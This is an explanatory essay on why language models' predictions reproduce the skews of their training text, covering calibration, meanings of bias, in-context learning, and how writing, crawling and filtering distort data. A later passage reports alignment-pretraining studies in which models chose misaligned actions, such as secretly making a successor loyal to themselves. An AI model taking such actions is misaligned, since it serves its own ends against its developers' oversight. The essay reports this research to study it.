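# Why language-model predictions are only as unbiased as their training text

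## What a language model predicts and what "unbiased" can mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a good model assigns nearly all of the probability to "Paris". ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants run on such models. To write a response, the model computes these probabilities, the software picks a continuation and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

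Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links some models' trouble with counting letters to this splitting, since a model may receive DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. A model computes each token's probability from the tokens before it, and the probability of a passage is the product of these probabilities. A model's context is the text it has to work from when someone uses it, which can include instructions, examples, documents and the conversation so far.

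Developers build these models in two stages. They first train a base model by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) classifies this stage as distribution estimation, because the target is the full range of continuations in the data, with their frequencies. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards. A reward applies to a single answer rather than a range of answers, so a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Developers usually limit this tendency by adding a penalty for drifting far from the base model.

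In probability theory, a prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing evidence about the case at hand, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Suppose it rains on one morning in five. Before looking outside, a person should give rain a probability of 20%. Then a neighbour walks past with an umbrella. If the neighbour carries it on 90% of rainy mornings and 10% of dry ones, the umbrella is nine times as probable when it is raining as when it is dry. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by nine gives posterior odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%. In a desert town where it rains on one morning in a hundred, the same evidence gives a posterior of about 8%.

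A language model's prior is implicit in its weights, and the context supplies the evidence. In-context learning is a change in the model's predictions caused by the context while the weights stay fixed.

### The world, the text and the model

Discussions of biased predictions easily confuse three quantities: how often things happen in the world, how often the training text mentions them (the training distribution), and the probabilities the model computes. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, which is the model's only source of information about the world.

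Causes of death illustrate the difference. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares what Americans died of in 2023 with what three national news outlets wrote about, for 15 causes that account for 76% of all deaths. The last column below is for a hypothetical model that is trained only on the *New York Times* coverage and fits it perfectly.

| Cause | World: share of deaths | Text: share of *New York Times* mentions | Model: perfect fit to the text |
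|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

Further training on this text could not improve the model, yet its figure for heart disease is ten times too low. Its figure for homicide is too high, because homicide caused under 1% of the deaths but received 43 times its share of the coverage. More text of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of each cause's share of coverage, but would not correct the figures for deaths. A wider choice of newspapers would not help much either, because the *Washington Post* and Fox News covered causes of death in nearly the same proportions.

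A newspaper that seldom covers heart disease can still report that heart disease kills more Americans than anything else. A model trained on that sentence may answer a direct question correctly but still write about a murder when it writes a story about a death. The training distribution includes both how often a text mentions something and what the text states about it, and the two can conflict.

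### Calibration, and against which frequencies

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability she announces. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts are not useful because they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model that gives every string equal probability passes the simple calibration test in their proof, even though it has no knowledge of the language.

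When a model answers a question, its confidence is the probability it gives to its most likely answer. The model is calibrated if, among all questions it answers with confidence *c*, the share of correct answers is also *c*. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this definition depends on which questions are included in the average. Calling a model "calibrated" is therefore incomplete without specifying those questions. For example, the newspaper model in the table is perfectly calibrated against the news but badly miscalibrated against death certificates.

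Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple ran more than 650 evaluations on models of very different sizes, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including some with under a billion weights. The researchers attribute this to the training penalty. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, simply lowering its confidence would reduce its penalty, so training should make that correction. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would reduce its penalty. They assume that training finds these corrections, which is plausible and supported by partial proofs and the experiments.

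This is consistent with the newspaper example. Trivia answers are facts that most texts get right, so a model that matches the text also matches the world. The theory also assumes that each set of test questions resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. Either condition may fail for a subject that the text covers thinly or lopsidedly, so good calibration on trivia is weak evidence about calibration on such subjects.

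Post-training often damages calibration. In the Apple experiments, many post-trained models were overconfident. A comparison of three related versions of one Mistral model is stronger evidence. The base model and a version trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version trained on preferences between answers was not. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward, according to OpenAI measurements reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. Scoring may be part of the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies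 tested post-trained models only in that format, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

### What "biased" can mean

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* defines bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. This definition is useful because it requires people to specify which standard they mean, and people who argue about biased models often have different standards in mind.

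*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) defines bias in the usual statistical way, as the expected value of an estimate minus the true value of the quantity. One wrong estimate is not enough to show bias. A bathroom scale is biased if it reads two kilos heavy on average, even if individual readings vary. The newspaper model's figure for heart disease has a bias of about minus 26 percentage points when measured against deaths, but zero when measured against its training text.

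Machine-learning researchers also use "bias" to mean a leaning that a learner has before it sees the data. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) traces this usage to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations, and most of them only memorise it. Without a prior, which is a bias towards some rules over others, a model has no basis for predicting anything new.

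Such a leaning reduces statistical bias if it is correct and increases it if it is wrong, and a stronger leaning has a larger effect in either case. *How to Shift Bias* calculates the effect for a learner that must guess a yes-or-no fact. Let *s* be the strength of the leaning, from 0 to 1, and *p* the learner's error rate when it has no leaning. The size of the statistical bias is (1 − *s*)*p* if the leaning is correct and (1 − *s*)*p* + *s* if it is wrong. With *p* at 5% and *s* at 0.8, a correct leaning cuts the bias from 5 percentage points to 1, and a wrong one raises it to 81.

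In news reports and in law, bias usually means unfair treatment of a group. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) shows how this sense differs from the statistical one. Courts in the United States use predictions of future crime when deciding whom to release before trial. Arrest records are a poor measure of crime, because police arrest members of some groups more readily than others for the same conduct. If someone could measure crime perfectly, the data would be free of statistical bias but could still carry what Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias, since crime rates reflect social conditions and choices about what to make a crime. A model that reproduced those rates exactly would be accurate, but a court might still have good reason not to act on its predictions.

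Unfairness can also arise after a system makes its estimate. Hellström and colleagues describe a bank whose system approves a loan only when its confidence passes a threshold. The system normally is less certain about smaller groups because it has less data on them, so it can reject applicants from those groups even when it has classed them as creditworthy.

The argument about training text concerns statistical bias, the systematic difference between a model's predictions and the world. Its conclusions don't settle questions of fairness, but they are relevant to them, because the people a model predicts least accurately are often people whom others already treat badly.

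### Three readings of one probability

Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.9 as the next word in a sentence about a coin toss. Wagner and Abend use this case to show that such a number can have at least three meanings. Suppose also that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

- As a forecast of text, the right number is the share of such sentences that continue with "heads". It could well exceed 60%, if writers favour the word.
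- As a choice of best answer, the right number is 100%. Someone who always says "heads" is correct 60% of the time, while someone who says it on a random 60% of occasions is correct only 52% of the time.
- As a belief about the world, the right number is 60%.

A model cannot satisfy all three with the same probability, and small changes in wording can change which one is appropriate. After the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows that fragment in text. If the prompt is instead a question about which word is most likely to follow the fragment, and "are" is the most common, its probability should be close to 1.

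Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants a belief about the world should ask the model to state a probability in its answer rather than read one off the token probabilities. They argue that much of the overconfidence researchers report in post-trained models is a category error, because those models are choosing answers. This explains a good deal, but it goes too far for base models. The Apple experiments put questions to base models, with five worked examples in the prompt, and the spread of sampled answers still tracked the chance of being correct, so a question in the prompt does not by itself turn the output into a best guess. Wagner and Abend also grant that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though less so than those taken from the tokens.

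The choice of reading matters most where people disagree. Asked about the shape of the Earth, a model might answer "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%, in line with a 2022 survey of American adults. Those percentages would be a good estimate of what Americans believe, but an absurd belief about the Earth. In one conversation out of ten, the model would tell the user with full confidence that the Earth is flat, without mentioning the other answers.

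### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the claim that language-model predictions are only as unbiased as their training text rests on the following premises.

1. **Training fits the text.** A base model's probabilities move towards the frequencies of its training text, so its prior follows those frequencies.
2. **The text differs from the world.** What people write about, and which people do the writing, departs systematically from what happens and who exists.
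3. **Short contexts leave much of the prior in place.** Evidence in a prompt can move a model's expectations, but a few sentences often move them too little, or the wrong way.
4. **Rare topics and under-represented groups suffer most.** A rare topic is one that seldom appears in the training text, however common it is in the world. An under-represented group is one whose share of the text, as authors or as subjects, falls short of its share of the population. In both cases the model has little relevant text to learn from, and its prior leans on other subjects and other people.

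Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. If all four hold, they support the claim that skewed text tends to produce skewed predictions, which is weaker than the original claim. The word "only" adds that no model can be less biased than its training text, and this needs a separate test. Many people would also take "only" to mean that a model passes on the bias of its text without weakening it or adding to it. There is some evidence that a model can be less biased than its text. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces certain errors that base models pick up from their text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

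## How training frequencies become a prior

The argument's first premise is that a base model's probabilities move towards the frequencies of its training text. This follows from the penalty that developers use in training.

### From log loss to frequencies

The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0 bits, one half gives 1 bit, and one in a thousand gives about 10 bits.

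Suppose the words "She poured herself a cup of" occur many times in the training text, and "tea" follows in 70% of cases and "coffee" in the other 30%. If the model gives "tea" a probability of *q* and "coffee" the remainder, its average penalty is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log (1 − *q*)

| Probability the model gives "tea" | Average penalty in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 1.10 |
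| 99% | 2.00 |

The penalty is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.7. Its slope is proportional to 0.3/(1 − *q*) − 0.7/*q*, which is negative when *q* is below 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above it. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the penalty, which raises *q* when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high. The same calculation works for other frequencies and extends to a whole vocabulary of tokens.

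Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the general result as a sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and cannot be reduced by any model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the text's probabilities and the model's. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. In the example, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and a model that gives "tea" a probability of 90% has an average loss 0.22 bits above that minimum.

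Nothing in this penalty depends on what people actually drink, just as nothing in the newspaper model's training depended on what people died of.

Most long passages occur only once in the training text, so a model can't just store a frequency for each. It uses the same weights for every passage, and a change that improves its prediction after one wording also changes its predictions after similar wordings. Its probabilities for a new passage therefore reflect frequencies pooled over many related ones. Real models also never quite reach the minimum training loss, and the remaining errors can be much larger on rare material.

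### The training text as a mixture of sources

Training text comes from newspapers, forums, manuals, novels and many other sources. Each source has its own patterns of writing, and its share of the text is its prior weight, *w*. A model predicting the next word on an unlabelled page has to work out what kind of page it is, just as a person would.

The probability of a passage in the text as a whole is the sum, over all sources, of each source's weight times the passage's probability in that source. To get the probability of the next token, divide the probability of the context plus that token by the probability of the context alone. The result is a weighted average of what each source would predict:

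P(next | context) = *w*₁(context) × P₁(next | context) + *w*₂(context) × P₂(next | context) + …

Given a context, the weight of each source is its share of the text multiplied by the probability of the context in that source, divided by the sum of these products over all sources. This is Bayes' rule, which also gave the 69% chance of rain in the example of the neighbour's umbrella. Log loss is lowest when a model matches the text's conditional frequencies, so the best possible predictor of mixed text is this Bayesian mixture, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into the model.

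Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the training documents are American and 10% are British. A letter contains the date 03/04/2019 and later spells out the month. American documents continue with "March" in 98% of such cases and "April" in 2%, and British documents do the reverse. The word "colour" appears in 20% of British documents and 1% of American ones, and "lorry" in 5% and 0.1%. Within each source, "colour" and "lorry" appear independently of each other and of the date.

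| Clues in the letter | Weight on American source | Weight on British source | Probability of "March" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 88% |
| "colour" | 31% | 69% | 32% |
| "colour" and "lorry" | 0.9% | 99.1% | 2.9% |

The same clue has less effect when the source it points to is rarer. If British documents made up 1% of the text, "colour" would still leave the probability of "March" at 82%.

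The 88% in the top row is correct for a letter picked at random from the training text, but badly wrong for one in a Leeds office where nearly every letter is British. The prior weight of a source reflects how much text it contributed, which may have little to do with how common its readers and writers are among the model's users.

### In-context learning as a choice between sources

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way. In their main illustration, GPT-3 is given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and assigns the highest probability to "Polish". On their account,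 the examples raise the weight of a pattern from short biographies in the training text, where a nationality tends to follow a name, and Curie's nationality, which isn't in the prompt, also comes from the training text.

Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. They prove that, as the number of examples grows, the model's most probable answer becomes the best answer under the concept behind the prompt. The proof covers only the top answer and leaves open whether the model's other probabilities are right. It also rests on several assumptions:

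- Each training document comes from a single concept. Given the concept, the tokens follow a hidden Markov model, a simple random process in which each token depends on an unobserved state and each state depends only on the one before.
- The model fits the training distribution exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training text.
- Each example carries more information about the concept than the noise that comes from joining unrelated examples together. Ordinary text seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a prompt of this kind is itself improbable text.

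The assumptions about hidden Markov models and exact fit don't hold for real text and real models. The researchers therefore built an artificial language, with five concepts and about 10 million tokens, in which they could control everything else. Small models trained on it became more accurate when given longer examples and more of them. When the training text contained only one concept, more examples did not help. In-context learning also failed when the prompt came from a concept missing from the training text. On this account, a prompt can raise the weight of something the model has already learned, but it cannot supply a pattern that the training text lacked. The researchers suggest that a model might overcome this limit by combining familiar parts in new ways.

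One of their results doesn't fit the theory neatly. With the smallest vocabulary, an LSTM, an older type of network, fitted the text slightly worse than a 12-layer transformer, the type behind current language models. Yet the LSTM answered 96% of the prompts correctly and the transformer 81%. Fit to the text can't fully explain this gap, so the design of the network must also affect how a model uses its context. Whether large models update by Bayes' rule is a separate dispute, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate one of the rule's requirements.

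### The prior in answers that the prompt settles

When a prompt fully determines the answer, an ideal reasoner's prior makes no difference, because the prompt rules out every wrong answer, however probable it was beforehand. For example, someone who decodes a cipher correctly should do as well on a strange message as on a familiar one.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that language models trained on internet text would be sensitive to the probability of their answers, even in tasks that involve no chance. They expected the probability of the inputs to matter too, but less. Their tests of GPT-4 supported the prediction about answers. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one.

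Two members of that team later helped to look for the cause inside a model. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied a post-trained version of Meta's publicly available Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They had it count a row of identical letters, decode words in which every letter had moved along the alphabet, and form an acronym from the first letters of a list of words. When counting, the model did well on multiples of ten but got most other lengths wrong every time.

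The cipher task produced an especially clear error when the model had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place. It worked out the letters correctly (i, n, f, i, d, e, l) but then answered "infield" instead of "infidel". The right answer begins with the token "inf", but the model chose the more probable token "in" and continued with "field".

Llama 3 passes each token through 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's state into the probabilities the model would give if it stopped there. To measure the prior, they asked the model to guess the answer before it had seen the encoded word. They then checked, for 10,000 words, whether each layer ranked the possible answers in the same order as the prior. Most layers matched the prior's order for nearly all the words or for almost none, so the prior seems to act at particular stages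 of the computation.

They also tried to reduce its influence. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Version of Llama 3 | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With "do not rely on your prior knowledge" in the prompt | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned throughout | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned in the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

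The added instruction contains no information about any answer, so the gains in counting and acronyms suggest that the model could already do much of what those tasks require. The cipher scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning, or further training on a few thousand examples of a task, had a larger effect, although none of the test answers appeared in those examples. After fine-tuning, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared and counting accuracy fell as the rows got longer, as one would expect if only the difficulty of the task mattered.

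Fine-tuning might have taught the model a skill as well as weakening its prior. Zhang and colleagues argue against this because fine-tuning helped less with two other tasks, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a requested number of letters. The answers to both are so rare in text that the model should have no strong prior about them. This comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since multiplication may be harder to learn from a few thousand examples.

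Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have also shown the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 often did better than earlier models, but its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers was still only 47% when the answers were least probable, compared with 92% when they were most probable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, often doubted their own decoded answers because the output made no sense in English. DeepSeek-R1 solved the decoding task anyway. But when it had to encode a message whose correct encoding was a meaningless string, it got the final string wrong in all five attempts, even when its intermediate steps were right. Five attempts at one string are weak evidence, but the pattern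 resembles the "infield" error.

Nobody seems to have published the same tests on the far more capable models of late 2026, so the current size of the effect is unknown. A model could avoid the problem by writing and running a short program to shift the letters.

### Measuring a prior by feeding answers back

Cipher errors show that a model has a prior but reveal little about what it contains. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method from psychology to find out. They told GPT-4 the age of a random man and asked it to predict how long he would live. If it answered 80, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 80, put that age into a fresh prompt and asked again. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each and treated the final answers as a sample from GPT-4's prior.

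To see why this could work, suppose we draw a lifespan from the model's prior and pick a random age within it. If the model answers by sampling a lifespan from its posterior given that age, the answer is another draw from the prior, because the prior and posterior come from the same joint distribution of ages and lifespans. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards the prior and eventually no longer depends on its starting point.

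Zhu and Griffiths tried the method on several everyday quantities, including cake baking times and film takings. The peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched those that earlier experiments had found in people. The main difference was in the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's answers were more accurate, probably because most text about pharaohs is written by historians, who know more about the subject than the average person.

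The method depends on the model drawing its answers at random from its posterior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, object that some models give nearly the same answer every time. They focus on a coin experiment in which Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 the results of 10 flips, asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more, and used the answer to simulate the next 10. Most chains ended close to 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4 expected coins to always land on the same side.

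A model with no such expectation could produce the same result. Suppose it always repeats the proportion it has just seen, so that 3 heads in 10 leads to a prediction of 30 in 100. The next 10 simulated flips might contain 2 heads or 4, and the number keeps changing from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because the model predicts only tails or only heads. A chain that starts at 3 heads ends at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior" because it comes from the procedure rather than from an expectation in the model.

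They propose starting the chains from different values. If the final distribution changes with the starting point, the chains have not converged on a prior. In the coin experiment, GPT-4o mini failed this test almost exactly as the calculation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed. None of their priors favoured extreme coins, and those of both Claude models centred on a fair coin. All the models passed in the lifespan experiment, so Zhu and Griffiths' lifespan results look more reliable than their coin results.

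A measurement is valid only if the chains agree, but their agreement does not guarantee that it is valid. A model that always gave its best estimate of a man's lifespan could also reach the same final distribution from any start, because choosing the next age at random soon removes the effect of the starting point. That distribution would contain no early deaths, since the best estimate for a young man is always a long life.

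### Changing the training text

To establish where a prior came from, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the model changes with it, because even a perfect measurement of the prior would not show its source.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears roughly three times as often in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish their data. The researchers trained small models of 163 million weights from scratch on samples of this text, to which they added some correctly answered comparisons. Early in training, the models tended to choose the name they had seen more often. They then chose by position in the question,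 and with enough added comparisons they learned to choose correctly.

The early habit is a reasonable guess for a system with no other information, because larger countries do get more mentions. To test whether the mentions caused it, Chan and colleagues selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The habit became much weaker, and nearly disappeared when they evened out the added comparisons as well. The models also learned to answer correctly sooner. With ordinary text, the habit faded during training but never disappeared, and the models stayed more accurate when the right answer was the more familiar name.

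OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights went through the same phases in the same order. In the largest one, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices at the first available checkpoint in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included most of the versions in which the model had to pick the smaller item, where the familiar name is usually wrong. Chan and colleagues did not alter the larger models' training text, so their causal evidence covers only the small ones. In the small models, they evened out the mentions by choosing different documents, which changed the subject matter along with the frequencies.

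Training text can affect a model's behavior as well as its predictions about the world. The web contains a lot about AI systems, from films about murderous computers to research on how a model might deceive its developers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such material shapes a model's own behavior. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, changing only the text about AI. They then told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with a choice of two actions. One action in each pair was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' intentions. In one scenario, the AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself.

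The researchers also generated documents in which AI systems faced similar choices, and added them to the training text of two versions. They based these documents on one set of test questions and kept a second set aside. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions kept aside |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
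| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned action, so the discussion of AI in ordinary web text appears to raise that rate. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to the held-out questions. Adding more bad examples made little difference, and none on the held-out questions.

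The added documents made up only about 1% of the text, yet they cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Training fits conditional frequencies, so the effect depends on the documents' share of the passages in which an AI faces this kind of choice, and they probably made up a large part of those passages.

Some of the effect survived post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on bad examples chose it less often than the ordinary one, which a simple theory of priors would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already been trained on examples of it. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

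The effect looks weaker in a larger model after more extensive training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI added them after the main training and before a long period of training in reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models differed in the expected direction, but by less. In ordinary conversations, good and bad examples led to similar behaviour on most tests. When the models carried out tasks by themselves as agents, neither kind of document made a clear difference. This was not an exact repeat of the original experiment, because OpenAI added the documents late and left out safety training.

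Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much later training it takes to displace a prior of this kind. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice of ship. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, because of the documents it had been trained on earlier. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that put profit first, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

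## Where training text departs from the world

If a model's prior follows the frequencies of its training text, its accuracy depends on how those frequencies arose. An event usually reaches the training text in four steps:

1. Someone writes about it.
2. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, collects the page.
3. The developer's filters, which remove unwanted text, keep the page.
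4. The developer gives the page's source some weight in the final mixture, for instance by training on it several times.

The reporting rate of an event is the average number of training documents that one such event produces after all four steps, counting repeats. It is the number of documents people write about the event, times the share that crawlers collect, times the share of those that filters keep, times the weight. With ∝ standing for "is proportional to", this gives

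text frequency ∝ world frequency × reporting rate

If every event is written about at the same rate, that rate cancels out when we turn frequencies into shares, so only differences in the rate between events cause a skew.

Suppose two kinds of accident each happen 1,000 times a year, but the first produces ten training documents per accident and the second produces one. About 91% of the documents will then be about the first kind. Modest skews at several steps can combine to produce this tenfold difference. It would arise if people wrote about the first kind twice as often, crawlers collected those pages at twice the rate, and filters kept them at two and a half times the rate.

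More text from the same sources removes random error but leaves the skew.

| Documents in the sample | Expected share for the first kind | Typical random error | Distance from the true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 2.9 points | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 91% | 0.29 points | 41 points |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 0.03 points | 41 points |

Real differences in coverage can be much larger than tenfold. In the *New York Times* figures on causes of death, each homicide got more than 400 times as much coverage as each death from heart disease.

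### What people write about, and who writes

Reporting bias is the tendency to write up the unusual and leave out the obvious. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites two examples from a 2013 study by Gordon and Van Durme. Writers seldom mention that grass is green, because readers already know it, and news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes happen more often. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects the omissions to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

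This bias is hard to measure because a standard of comparison taken from text has the same bias. An earlier test of how models assign colours to objects took the true colours from Wikipedia. *The World of an Octopus* used people's answers instead.

The same gap seems to affect human learners. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the usual colours of animals fit the inadequate colour information in sighted people's language. This suggests the problem comes at least partly from the text rather than from the design of language models.

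The people who write training text are also unrepresentative of people in general. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied the self-descriptions on 10.3 million English-language websites. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Of the about two million individuals who named a role or occupation, 1.1 million named one in arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. Most of the sites that the researchers could locate were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

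People also write about some places much more than others. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) took English image captions from three large datasets and traced them to countries, using captions for 20 everyday things such as houses and flags. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0% of the samples and Africa 3.8%, although Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). Captions are only one kind of text, and the pattern depends on the language. Captions in four other languages came mostly from countries where people speak those languages.

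Record-keeping habits can affect who gets documented as much as wealth does. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examined the people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Wikidata lists German as a language for 26.5% of them, though under 2% of the world's population speaks German. Women make up 18.1% of the people listed with German and 47.2% of those listed with Czech. Notable Germans are unlikely to be that much more male than notable Czechs, so much of the difference probably comes from which records volunteers and institutions chose to add.

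### What crawlers collect

The best public evidence about the next step comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes regular archives of the web. Its pages make up more than three quarters of the documents in all but two of the open training corpora examined in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025).

English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to figures quoted in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). Turkish had 1.3%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists crawl shares beside numbers of speakers. Czech, with about 10 million speakers, had 1.15% of pages, while Arabic, with about 370 million, had 0.65%. The crawl therefore held about 65 times as many pages per speaker in Czech as in Arabic. Fijian had about one page in a million.

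Domain names roughly indicate which regions web pages come from. In 2026, European domains supplied 29.7% of Common Crawl's pages, Asian domains 8.9%, South American domains 3.0% and African domains 0.6%, up from 0.03% for Africa in 2009. Another 45% of pages came from .com and .net addresses, which could belong to anyone, so these figures do not measure where authors live.

A language's share of a web crawl depends on both what people publish and what the crawler finds, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts English at only 22% of pages on the million most visited websites. OBDILCI says that earlier methods favoured English because they handled multilingual sites badly. If OBDILCI is right, a large part of the English lead in the crawl may come from collection and measurement rather than from the web itself.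 But the 22% figure comes from one group's method and a different set of sites, so subtracting it from the crawl's English share would not show how large that part is.

Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content", and it now asks speakers of other languages to submit addresses for the crawler to visit. It also warns that highly ranked domains tend to be under-represented, because the crawler obeys website owners who ask it to stay away and limits its requests to avoid overloading servers. The crawler now cuts off files after five mebibytes, but until March 2025 the limit was one mebibyte, roughly a million characters of plain English.

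A crawler can only collect what someone has put online. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that some communities digitised their historical records late or unevenly, which leaves less of their past for a model to learn from.

When a language has little text, a single publisher can supply a large part of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb-2, a multilingual training dataset built from web crawls. State media made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages, 1.0% of the Russian, 3.4% of the Turkish and 5.3% of the Arabic. In several languages with little text online, the outlets of one or a few governments supplied between 5% and 18% of the pages. The Chinese and Russian shares are small, even though China and Russia publish a great deal of state media, because so much other text exists in those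 languages.

### What filters discard

Raw web pages include spam, menus and error messages, so developers filter them heavily. Some filters apply rules, such as a minimum length or a list of banned words. Others are classifiers that score each page by how closely it resembles a collection the developer considers good, often Wikipedia or books.

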